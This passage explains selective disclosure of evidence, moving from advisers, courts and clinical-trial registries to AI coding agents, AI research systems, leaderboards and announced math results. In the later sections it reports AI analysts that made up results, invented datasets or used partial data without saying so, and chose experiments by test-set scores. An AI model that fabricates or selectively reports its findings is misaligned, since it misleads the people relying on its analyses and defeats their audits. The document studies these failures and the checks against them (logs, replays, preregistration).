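Two advisers who gather their own evidence will usually have some, but not all, of their studies in common. Suppose six schools have tried the program, and the officer judges it by the evidence she sees, without allowing for what may have been withheld.

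| Who holds the studies | Grades | Grades the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Only the adviser | 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the rival | 2 | none |

The true average is 1. She would have estimated 2 from the adviser alone and 0 from the rival alone, but with both she estimates 4/3. Between them they disclose both shared studies, but the adviser hides two private failures and the rival hides one private success. These omissions partly cancel out, and the estimate is still too high because the adviser hides more results.

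A careful officer can also learn from what the rival does not show. In an earlier example, the adviser had two studies with probability 1/3 and three with probability 2/3, and an officer who saw two 2s estimated the quality at 14/9, or 1.56. Suppose a rival has found each study with probability 1/2 and shows any that would lower the officer's estimate. The rival exposes half of the hidden 0s, so when she sees two 2s and the rival shows nothing, the file is as likely to be complete as incomplete, and her estimate rises to 5/3, or 1.67. If the adviser has nothing to hide, her estimate is still 0.33 below the true value, compared with 0.44 without the rival.

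If the rival finds each study with probability 0.9, the estimate rises to 1.86. The adviser then hides more kinds of result. With grades of 2, 2 and 1, he would get only 1.67 by showing everything, so he now leaves out the 1 and hopes that the rival has missed it. The officer is still much better informed, because the rival finds the hidden study nine times out of ten.

### Who bears the burden of proof

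When neither side has proved a point, the officer must still decide what to believe about it. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studied an arbitrator who sets the compensation that a defendant must pay a plaintiff. Both parties can submit verifiable evidence, but neither can prove how much he knows, so unraveling fails. Shin found a class of equilibria in which the arbitrator still follows a simple rule that requires only a probability distribution over the facts relevant to the award. Parameters of that distribution represent her uncertainty about how well informed the parties are.

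A list of schools shows how such a rule works. The officer knows which schools tried the program, and each succeeded with probability r. The adviser has learned any given school's result with probability θ_A, and the rival with probability θ_B. The adviser shows every success he knows of, and the rival every failure. Nobody mentions a successful school if the adviser has not learned its result, which has probability r(1 − θ_A). Nobody mentions a failed one if the rival has not learned its result, which has probability (1 − r)(1 − θ_B). The chance that an unmentioned school succeeded is therefore

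q = r(1 − θ_A) / [r(1 − θ_A) + (1 − r)(1 − θ_B)].

She counts each proven success as 1, each proven failure as 0 and each unmentioned school as q. Since q lies between 0 and 1, the adviser gains by proving a success and the rival by proving a failure, so both keep to their strategies. If θ_B is zero, the formula becomes the one for the manager who sanitizes his reports. The formula holds whether or not the two advisers tend to know about the same schools, because only the adviser would have mentioned a success and only the rival a failure.

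| Adviser knows the result | Rival knows the result | Chance that an unmentioned school succeeded (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.17 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.71 |

The burden of proof falls on the better-informed side. If the adviser knows 80 percent of the results and the rival knows 50 percent, the decision-maker counts an unmentioned school as a probable failure, since the adviser would probably have heard of a success and reported it. If they are equally well informed, she can treat unmentioned schools as though neither side had selected which results to report. When r is not 0.5, the burden also depends on which result was more likely to begin with.

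For an award that can take any value between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives a threshold T, the amount the arbitrator sets when both parties are silent. A plaintiff who knows the true loss proves it if it is above T, and a defendant who knows it does so if it is below. To find T, she multiplies the probability of every loss above T by the chance that the plaintiff is uninformed, and of every loss below T by the chance that the defendant is. T must equal the average loss under this adjusted distribution. If all losses are equally likely at the start,

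T / (1 − T) = √[(1 − θ_P) / (1 − θ_D)],

where θ_P and θ_D are the chances that the plaintiff and the defendant know the loss. With θ_P at 0.84 and θ_D at 0.36, an unproven claim earns 1/3 instead of 1/2. If the defendant never knows anything, T is the threshold from Dye's model of a single sender.

Both calculations assume that the officer or arbitrator knows how well informed each side is. If she does not, she has to judge it from the evidence each side produces, as investors did with the manager who hid his failures.

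### Two private pools and a reader who does not correct

In *Countervailing Curation*, Cao and Sun (2026) ask how an editor should divide space between two opposed advocates when readers average what they see, making no allowance for how either side chose its evidence. Each advocate has a separate pool of results and can leave out any of them. The editor assigns the space before anyone knows the results, and any unused space stays empty.

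In one example, one result in five is a 9 and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants readers to reach a high number and shows only 9s, while the other shows only 4s. If an editor prints equal numbers of each, readers estimate 6.5. If the editor instead gives each advocate the same amount of space in advance, the first fills a fifth of it with 9s and the second fills four fifths with 4s. One printed result in five is then a 9, and readers estimate 5.

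More generally, an advocate gains by showing a result only if it lies on her side of the readers' current average. Cao and Sun prove that for any set of results, every equilibrium leads to the same average, c, with one advocate showing everything above c and the other everything below it. If r is the first advocate's share of the space and the pools are large, c in the example satisfies

r × 1/5 × (9 − c) = (1 − r) × 4/5 × (c − 4).

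c is 5 when r is 0.5 and 6.5 when r is 0.8. In the second case, the printed results contain equal numbers of 9s and 4s, so equal numbers can be a sign that one side had four times as much space.

Giving an advocate more space also makes her more selective. Suppose that results are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the first advocate has half the space, the readers' average is 0.5, and she shows every result above that, which fills half of her space. If she has 80 percent, the average rises to 2/3, so she shows only results above 2/3 and fills a third of her space.

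Equal space gives the right answer only if the two pools come from the same distribution. If one side can more easily produce favorable results, it should get less space. The right share usually depends on the truth the editor is trying to convey, in which case he has to compromise. The result for finite pools also assumes that the advocates see each other's results before choosing.

Readers in this model overlook the places an advocate leaves empty. In the example with 9s and 4s, a reader who understood that the first advocate's empty places stand for 4s and the second's for 9s could reconstruct all the results. The students in the urn experiment fell between these two kinds of reader, since they corrected only partly for what was missing. Cao and Sun show that more space still makes an advocate more selective if readers give an empty place some weight, but less than a printed result.

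### Questions about what is missing

An opponent who lacks the hidden evidence can still question the person who may have hidden it. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) studies a court that does not know how many pieces of evidence exist. The cross-examiner tries to persuade the court that the witness is withholding evidence, which, surprisingly, can make the court's judgments worse.

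Suppose a farmer sues a factory over a ruined crop, and at the start each is equally likely to be in the right. If the farmer's investigation succeeds, he finds an expert's report that is right 80 percent of the time. Half the time he also finds a laboratory test that shows for certain who is right. The factory has no access to the evidence. If the report favors the farmer but the test does not, he will show only the report.

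In 2,000 successful investigations, the court sees on average 600 favorable reports with no test. In 500 of these cases no test exists, and the farmer is in the right in 400 of them. In the remaining 100 of the 600, he is hiding a test that proves him wrong. Since two thirds of the 600 farmers are in the right, the court finds for all of them and makes 200 mistakes.

Now the factory's lawyer questions the farmers about missing evidence. Honest farmers usually answer better than those with something to hide, but some honest farmers get confused and contradict themselves.

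| Farmer's answers | No test exists | Hiding a test | Total | Farmer in the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 350 | 10 | 360 | 280 |
| Middling | 100 | 20 | 120 | 80 |
| Poor | 50 | 70 | 120 | 40 |

The lawyer wants the court to reject as many farmers as possible, so he asks questions that make middling and poor answers look equally bad, and avoids follow-ups that would tell them apart. The court sees 240 farmers do badly. Exactly half of them are in the right, and the court finds for the factory in a tie, so it rejects all 240. It now wrongly rejects 120 farmers and wrongly accepts 80, again making 200 mistakes. The lawyer adds honest farmers to the rejected group until the court is almost ready to believe the group, and at that point ruling for either side is equally likely to be wrong.

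Cross-examination does its damage earlier, when the farmer decides how hard to investigate. If he finds the evidence, cross-examination lowers his chance of winning from 55 to 43 percent, including the cases that a favorable test settles. Suppose a case is worth 1 to him and finding the evidence with probability e costs him e²/2. He then chooses an e equal to his chance of winning with the evidence, so he finds it in 43 percent of cases instead of 55. When he finds nothing, the court rules for the factory and is wrong half the time. Over all cases, the court's error rate rises from 31 to 35 percent.

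Redirect examination, in which the farmer's own lawyer questions him again, can repair much of this. Her follow-up questions separate the middling answers from the poor ones. The court now accepts the 120 farmers with middling answers, and its mistakes in the 600 cases fall to 160. The farmer's effort recovers only partly, to 49 percent, so the overall error rate is 32 percent, slightly above what it was without questioning. With other numbers it could be lower. Fluet and Lanzi prove that cross-examination followed by redirect extracts as much as possible from evidence the party already has, but the weaker incentive to investigate remains. They conclude that a procedure that allows cross-examination should also allow redirect or a substitute, such as questions from the judge.

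Their model assumes that questioning is imperfect, because if the court could detect every omission without error, nobody would hide anything. A register of tests can allow nearly perfect detection of omissions among the tests it lists.

### Listing the tests in advance

Suppose the purchasing officer keeps a register and ignores any pilot that the adviser did not enter before it began. He enters five and later shows her one favorable result. As before, a pilot comes out favorable with probability 0.6 if the program is good and 0.3 if it is bad. Taken at face value, this result raises her belief that the program is good from 0.5 to 0.67. But if she reads the four missing results as failures, her belief falls to 0.18, and he would do better to report any other successes he has. Unraveling works again because she knows N. An adviser who entered only one pilot can now prove that he has no others,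 just as a sender with known capacity could by showing every test he was able to run.

The adviser must register each pilot before he knows its result, since otherwise he could wait and register only his successes. He must also specify what the pilot will measure. If he can choose among five measures of progress after seeing the data, one registered pilot gives him five results to pick from, just as five unregistered pilots would. He may also try the program informally at twenty schools and then register pilots at the three where it went best. The register would be complete, but it would not show how he chose the schools.

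Clinical trials are the best-known use of registers of tests. Under a 2007 US law, the sponsors of certain trials must report results to the registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. A rule that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covers. The first deadlines under the rule fell in January 2018.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, found that compliance was poor and not improving. As of 16 September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had reported 1,722 (40.9 percent) on time and 2,686 (63.8 percent) in total, including late reports. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei quote the on-time count as 722, which does not match the percentage. The other 1,523 trials had no results in the registry, though some of their results may have appeared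 in journals.

At that date, the reporting rule applied to only a small part of the registry's 316,342 trials. DeVito and colleagues excluded 294,817 trials that the rule did not cover, 16,650 that were not yet due to report, and 666 with official permission to delay. According to the FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, mandatory reporting excludes Phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people, and feasibility studies of medical devices. A company can therefore use early studies to learn privately which products are worth testing in a trial whose results it must report.

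### Why results are missing

With a register, the receiver knows that a trial exists, but she still has to work out why its results are missing. In 2019, about 36 of every 100 trials whose results were due had not reported them. Suppose that half of all trials turn out badly, and that sponsors either forget to report, whatever the result, or deliberately hide a bad one. If oversight explains 16 of the 36 missing results, then 28 of the 36 are bad, or 78 percent. If it explains 30, then 21 are bad, or 58 percent. In both cases a trial with missing results is more likely than the average trial to have gone badly, but the receiver would be wrong to assume that it did.

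Some evidence suggests that sponsors often fail to report results through oversight. DeVito and colleagues found that companies were more likely to report than universities and other non-industry sponsors, although companies should report least if financial interest were the main reason for silence. US government sponsors had the lowest on-time rate, 31.4 percent, and sponsors with many registered trials did much better than those with few. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that in France, registries had results within three years for only 21 percent of public-sector trials completed in 2021, compared with 69 percent of private-sector ones. Lawyers quoted in Al-Faruque's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (2026) say that sponsors may not know about the requirement or may forget the deadline.

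Other evidence is consistent with deliberate hiding. DeVito and colleagues found that, among overdue trials, those run by companies were more likely than others to stay unreported. FDA commissioner Marty Makary says that companies suppress unfavorable results "far too often". None of these figures shows how the missing trials turned out, so they cannot establish how much of the nonreporting is strategic.

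The most recent US figure comes from the FDA, which said in April 2026 that 29.6 percent of the studies very likely to fall under the rule had no results in the registry. It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on 30 March. The 2020 study's figure was 36 percent, but the agency identified covered trials differently, so the fall may not be a real improvement. Reporting seems more common for studies that companies are required or have promised to carry out after a drug's approval. According to RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 article by a society of regulatory specialists, sponsors had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and published the vast majority of the results.

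Enforcement has been weak. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, and DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fine. Al-Faruque found none on the agency's website for the five years to April 2026. The FDA sends a preliminary notice and then a notice of noncompliance before it seeks a penalty. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that Duchesnay and Addex received noncompliance letters in October.

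Doctors and insurers can use the register without waiting for fines. DeVito and colleagues set up a public website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor. Anyone weighing a company's favorable trials can count its overdue ones there, ask the company to explain them, and trust the favorable trials less if it does not.

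## AI systems that choose among their own analyses

A clinical trial takes years and involves many people, so outsiders can often find out that it took place. An AI system can analyze one dataset in dozens of ways within an hour, and someone who reads only its report cannot tell how many it tried. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 20 percent of quantitative social scientists, and 39 percent of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents, which are programs that use a large language model to write code, run it and decide from the output what to do next.

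### Who does the selecting

Suppose the adviser has test scores for 2,000 pupils, some of whom used the reading program, and asks a coding agent whether the program helped. The agent must decide which pupils to leave out, which test to use and which differences between schools to adjust for. Each combination of choices is one analysis. The officer can check an analysis by running its code on the same scores, so each analysis counts as a verifiable item.

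N is the number of analyses the agent has completed, K is the number that fit in the report, and capacity is the number of further analyses the agent could run. Capacity for pilot studies depended on how many schools would agree to take part, but for a coding agent it depends mainly on computing time, which is cheap. The officer has little idea how much computing time the adviser has used.

The sender could be the AI system, its user or its developer, and more than one of them may select.

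| Who selects | What they choose among | Who can count the total |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Analyses within one run | Anyone with the full log of the run |
| The user | Runs, prompts and models | The user and, in part, the companies that supply the models |
| The developer | Versions of a model, or problems it has solved | The developer |

If the agent reports the best of five analyses, and the adviser runs it four times and keeps the best report, the officer sees the best of twenty analyses. If the program has no effect and each analysis independently has a 5 percent chance of a favorable result, the chance of at least one favorable result is 23 percent with five analyses and 64 percent with twenty. Even with a complete log of the run the adviser kept, the officer would see only five of the twenty analyses.

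### Selection without a motive

In the earlier examples, the officer inferred the adviser's selection rule from what he wanted. But her correction depends only on the rule itself, which determines what the sender shows from each possible pool. If an agent always reports the most favorable of twenty analyses, she has to make the same correction whether the user asked for good news, the developer rewarded impressive reports in training, or a programmer made a mistake. If an adviser is desperate for a sale but runs only one analysis and reports it whatever it shows, she doesn't need to correct his report for selection.

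Knowing the motive can still help her predict how the rule will change. An adviser who wants the sale may respond to a logging requirement by making his first attempts on another computer, whereas a programming mistake will keep causing the same selection.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found this kind of selection in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can carry out a research project from the first idea to the finished paper. They invented a task, classifying strings of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen it in training.

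In one experiment, each system had to choose four of twenty datasets to test its method on. The datasets ranged from easy to very hard and had random names, and the systems saw the best previous score on each. They tended to choose datasets with high previous scores or the first few on the list, but they did not favor datasets where their own methods did well. Luo and colleagues also found no evidence that the systems deliberately reported only flattering measures of performance.

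Both systems later select which experiments to report using an internal score that takes into account results on the test set, the data held back to check how a method does on new cases. This score favored experiments with strong test results even when the training or validation results were weak. If a method classifies 70 percent of cases correctly, its measured accuracy on 1,000 test cases has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The best result among twenty equally good versions would then be about 2.7 points too high on average if their errors were independent.

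### What the user's prompt changes

The models give the sender a fixed preference, but an AI system's preference may depend on the user's instructions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) measured this dependence by giving AI analysts a dataset, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and leaving all other decisions to them. The three hypotheses were that soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, that AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and that people who watch more TV news have policy views closer to their stated ideology.

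The study used four language models and five prompts. One prompt was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. A fourth asked for analyses that supported the hypothesis but stayed within conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Another AI system audited the full transcript of every run, and 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67 percent) passed.

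On the TV question, even the runs that passed disagreed about the direction of the effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the prompt that encouraged p-hacking than with the skeptical prompt, by 34 percentage points on the TV question and 66 on the programming question. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

The audit narrowed these differences but did not remove them. It rejected 23 percent of runs with the neutral prompt and 57 percent of those with the p-hacking prompt. It judged each run separately, so it could not detect a user who makes several sound runs and keeps the one he likes. If a third of sound runs support a hypothesis, a user who makes ten sound runs has a 98 percent chance of getting at least one that supports it.

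A sender who uses AI to analyze data can get varied results without changing the prompt. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on one task with one dataset and found that two AI agents could reach different conclusions. The models wrote their code in a single attempt, so the results may differ for agents that can revise their work.

Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose their exact prompts along with their code and data. From the prompt, the officer would learn a good deal about whether a report is biased and in which direction, which Dziuda's decision maker had to guess. The officer would still not learn how many times the adviser used the prompt.

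### Private versions on a leaderboard

Developers can also select among whole models. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million of these comparisons and audited 243 models from 42 providers. They report that the leaderboard allowed a few providers to privately test many versions and withdraw any scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

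A company has good reason to release its best version, but the score that version was chosen for is partly luck. Suppose the true strengths of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, and so do the chance errors in their scores. The best score will then be about 28 points above the average, and half of that will be luck. A reader who knows there were 27 versions can subtract 14 points from the best score. With only three versions, luck would add about 6 points.

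Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, so that readers can see the whole pool. They also suggest a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time for each provider. That limit alone would not reveal N, because a provider could test nine batches of three in succession.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the leaderboard was showing Cohere's model to users less often than its competitors' models. They acknowledge that the leaderboard began as an academic project and that some of its problems may have developed gradually through concessions to large providers.

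### Correlated analyses and faulty items

Most of the earlier calculations assume that the items are independent given the true state. Twenty analyses of the same pupils are not independent, because any chance peculiarity of that group can affect all of them. This dependence makes selection less harmful, since an adviser has less to choose from when most of his analyses give similar answers.

Suppose a program is equally likely to work or not. Each analysis comes out favorable with probability 0.8 if the program works and 0.05 if it does not. The agent runs twenty analyses with normally distributed errors and reports a favorable one if there is one.

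| Correlation between any two analyses | Chance of a favorable report if the program has no effect | Correct belief after a favorable report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 19% | 0.84 |
| 0 (independent) | 64% | 0.61 |

The officer therefore needs to know how similar the analyses are as well as how many there were. If she corrects for twenty independent analyses when the correlation between their results is 0.8, she will be too skeptical. Full disclosure is also less useful when the analyses overlap, because twenty favorable results from the same group of pupils would be much weaker evidence than twenty from separate groups.

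The models also assume that every item is genuine, but AI systems often violate this assumption. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that the AI analyst had made up the results in some confident reports and, in others, had repeated published findings from its training data instead of analyzing the dataset. Luo and colleagues found that both of their systems sometimes made up their own datasets, or used only part of the data provided, without mentioning it in the paper.

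Rerunning the code exposes an invented number but not faulty input data. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) studies researchers who use language models to label texts, where the choice of model and prompt changes the labels. Suppose the adviser has a model label teachers' comments on the program as positive or negative, and tries ten prompts until the labels look good. If he also tries twenty analyses for each set of labels, he has 200 results to choose from. The officer can repeat his calculation exactly and get the same misleading answer, so she would have to go back to the comments to see what he had done.

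### Mathematical results with and without a total

AI companies also choose which mathematical results to announce. In early August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no news of how many other problems the company had paid to attempt but failed to solve. In September, OpenAI said its model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but did not say which ones.

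OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to the company's repository. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve. Mathematicians can therefore estimate how often the model succeeded, but they cannot tell whether it failed mainly in their own field.

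Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of 9 percent. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts are the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, so the model may have solved other problems too. Some of the published proofs may be wrong.

The number of attempts hardly matters when a computer has checked the proof. Even a bad program will have a favorable pilot study if enough are run, but a false statement has no valid proof, however many attempts the model makes. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A reader who trusts Lean can accept a proof without knowing how many attempts failed, though she still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

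The number of attempts matters more for unchecked proofs. Suppose that for 1 percent of the problems it cannot solve, the model writes a proof with a flaw that nobody at the company notices. If the model tried 4,000 problems and the company published 372 proofs, about 37 of those proofs would be flawed. If the model tried only 400 problems and the company still published 372 proofs, the expected number of flawed proofs would be less than one.

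Hindustan Times counts 127 solved problems with formal proofs, about a third of the total. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have formal proofs. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

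Selection still matters when judging what the model can do. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), by a research group that tests AI systems, describes AI contributions to research mathematics as an "existence proof". These contributions show that a system can solve some important problems, but not how often it will.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, measured the success rate of five AI systems on a fixed set of 68 problems. Bloom chose the problems from a list of 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty, and each system had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean. Each system got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time (Epoch AI, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent. A reader can take this figure at face value because she knows how many problems the model tried and how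 many attempts it had.

By 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved a combined 17 of the 68 problems on Epoch AI's list. The list marks the solutions that came from Epoch AI's official runs. For the other solutions, there may be no record of how many people and systems tried and failed, so 17 out of 68 is not the success rate of any one system.

The 3 percent and the 9 percent are not directly comparable either, because the models, problems and budgets differed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* also says that having to write proofs in Lean is an additional burden on the systems. Most of OpenAI's results did not have to meet that requirement.

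The number of attempts at each problem is also uncertain. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. If the model had made ten independent attempts at each problem, each with the same chance of success, a 9 percent success rate per problem would mean that about 1 percent of attempts succeeded.

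### Run logs and replays

A complete log of a run shows every analysis the agent tried, so the reader can count N for that run. Luo and colleagues tested how much this helps by having a language model look for the four kinds of flaw they had studied, including selective reporting. The model was right 51 percent of the time, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74 percent of the time when it also had the logs and code. They recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for research by autonomous AI systems.

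An auditor that is wrong in a quarter of cases still misses a lot, partly because logs are long and it is hard to know what to look for. Bertran and colleagues sorted their AI analysts' decisions into a fixed list of categories. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 recovered items fell outside that list, and in one example an unlisted decision changed the conclusion.

A log also covers only one run, and the adviser can withhold the logs of other runs. The company that supplies the model could keep a record, which the adviser could not edit, of every run on a given dataset. But he could still do some runs with another company's model or on his own computer. A log is therefore most convincing when someone other than the adviser starts the run and sets its budget, as in the Erdős benchmark.

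Coding agents also allow a check that would not work with a human adviser. *Inference after coding agents* describes how to reset an agent and replay it on many resampled versions of the data. Because the agent's output includes code, the method can also run the reported analysis on every version. It then estimates how often the agent chooses that analysis again when the result looks favorable, and corrects the reported p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as strong if there were no effect.

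As a simplified example, suppose an analysis comes out favorable in 50 of 1,000 datasets with no effect. The agent reports 60 percent of the favorable results, or 30, and 10 percent of the other 950, or 95. Of the 125 reported results, 30 are favorable, or 24 percent. The officer should therefore judge a favorable report against a chance rate of 24 percent rather than 5 percent.

She does not need to know N or anyone's motives, because the replays measure the selection rule directly. But they measure only the agent's part of it, so if the adviser ran the agent four times and kept the best report, replaying single runs would not detect his choice among them. To run the replays, she needs the data, the prompt and the same version of the model, which its developer may have changed or withdrawn.

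### Plans fixed in advance

A plan for an analysis, like an entry in the register of pilots, helps the officer only if the adviser files it before he sees any results. If the dataset already exists, an agent can spend an hour searching for a favorable analysis and then file it as the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) concludes that traditional preregistration cannot protect statistical analyses that rely on language models. It proposes writing the plan for the next model, whose answers nobody can have seen yet. This suits studies in which the model's answers are the data, but for a study of pupils' scores, the adviser would have to file his plan before the pupils took the test.

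The plan also has to be detailed. Every AI analyst in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues worked with a fixed hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate, and they still reached opposite conclusions. A further test drew on an earlier study in which 29 human teams had analyzed the same data on red cards and 20 had found significant evidence of bias. The researchers gave AI analysts one team's documented method and let them depart from it where they judged it necessary. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one, and none of the decisions the team had left undocumented changed the conclusion. The test covered only one method and one dataset, but it suggests that a detailed plan can leave little room for selection.

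### A second AI adviser

A second AI adviser with the same data can recreate analyses that the first one left out, whereas a rival human adviser can expose a hidden study only if they have it too. The officer could ask the second AI to look for reasonable analyses in which the program does not work. If it finds many, she knows that the first report depended on particular choices.

The overlap between the two pools is less useful when both advisers make the same mistake. Bertran and colleagues warn that language models may share blind spots because of their training data. Suppose each adviser misses a certain kind of flaw 30 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 9 percent of the time. If a shared blind spot makes both miss it in 20 percent of cases, and they err independently in the rest, both miss it about 21 percent of the time. Using models from different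 developers may reduce shared blind spots, but cannot remove them if the models learned from similar texts.

The officer should commission the second opinion herself, because an adviser who commissions it can ask several systems and show her only an answer that matches his advice.

The officer could also run many analyses with a neutral prompt instead of using opposing advisers. Bertran and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of such results instead of a single one. She would then know N because she had set it, and could see whether the adviser's result was typical. But she would need the pupils' scores as well as his report, and he may be unwilling or not allowed to share them.
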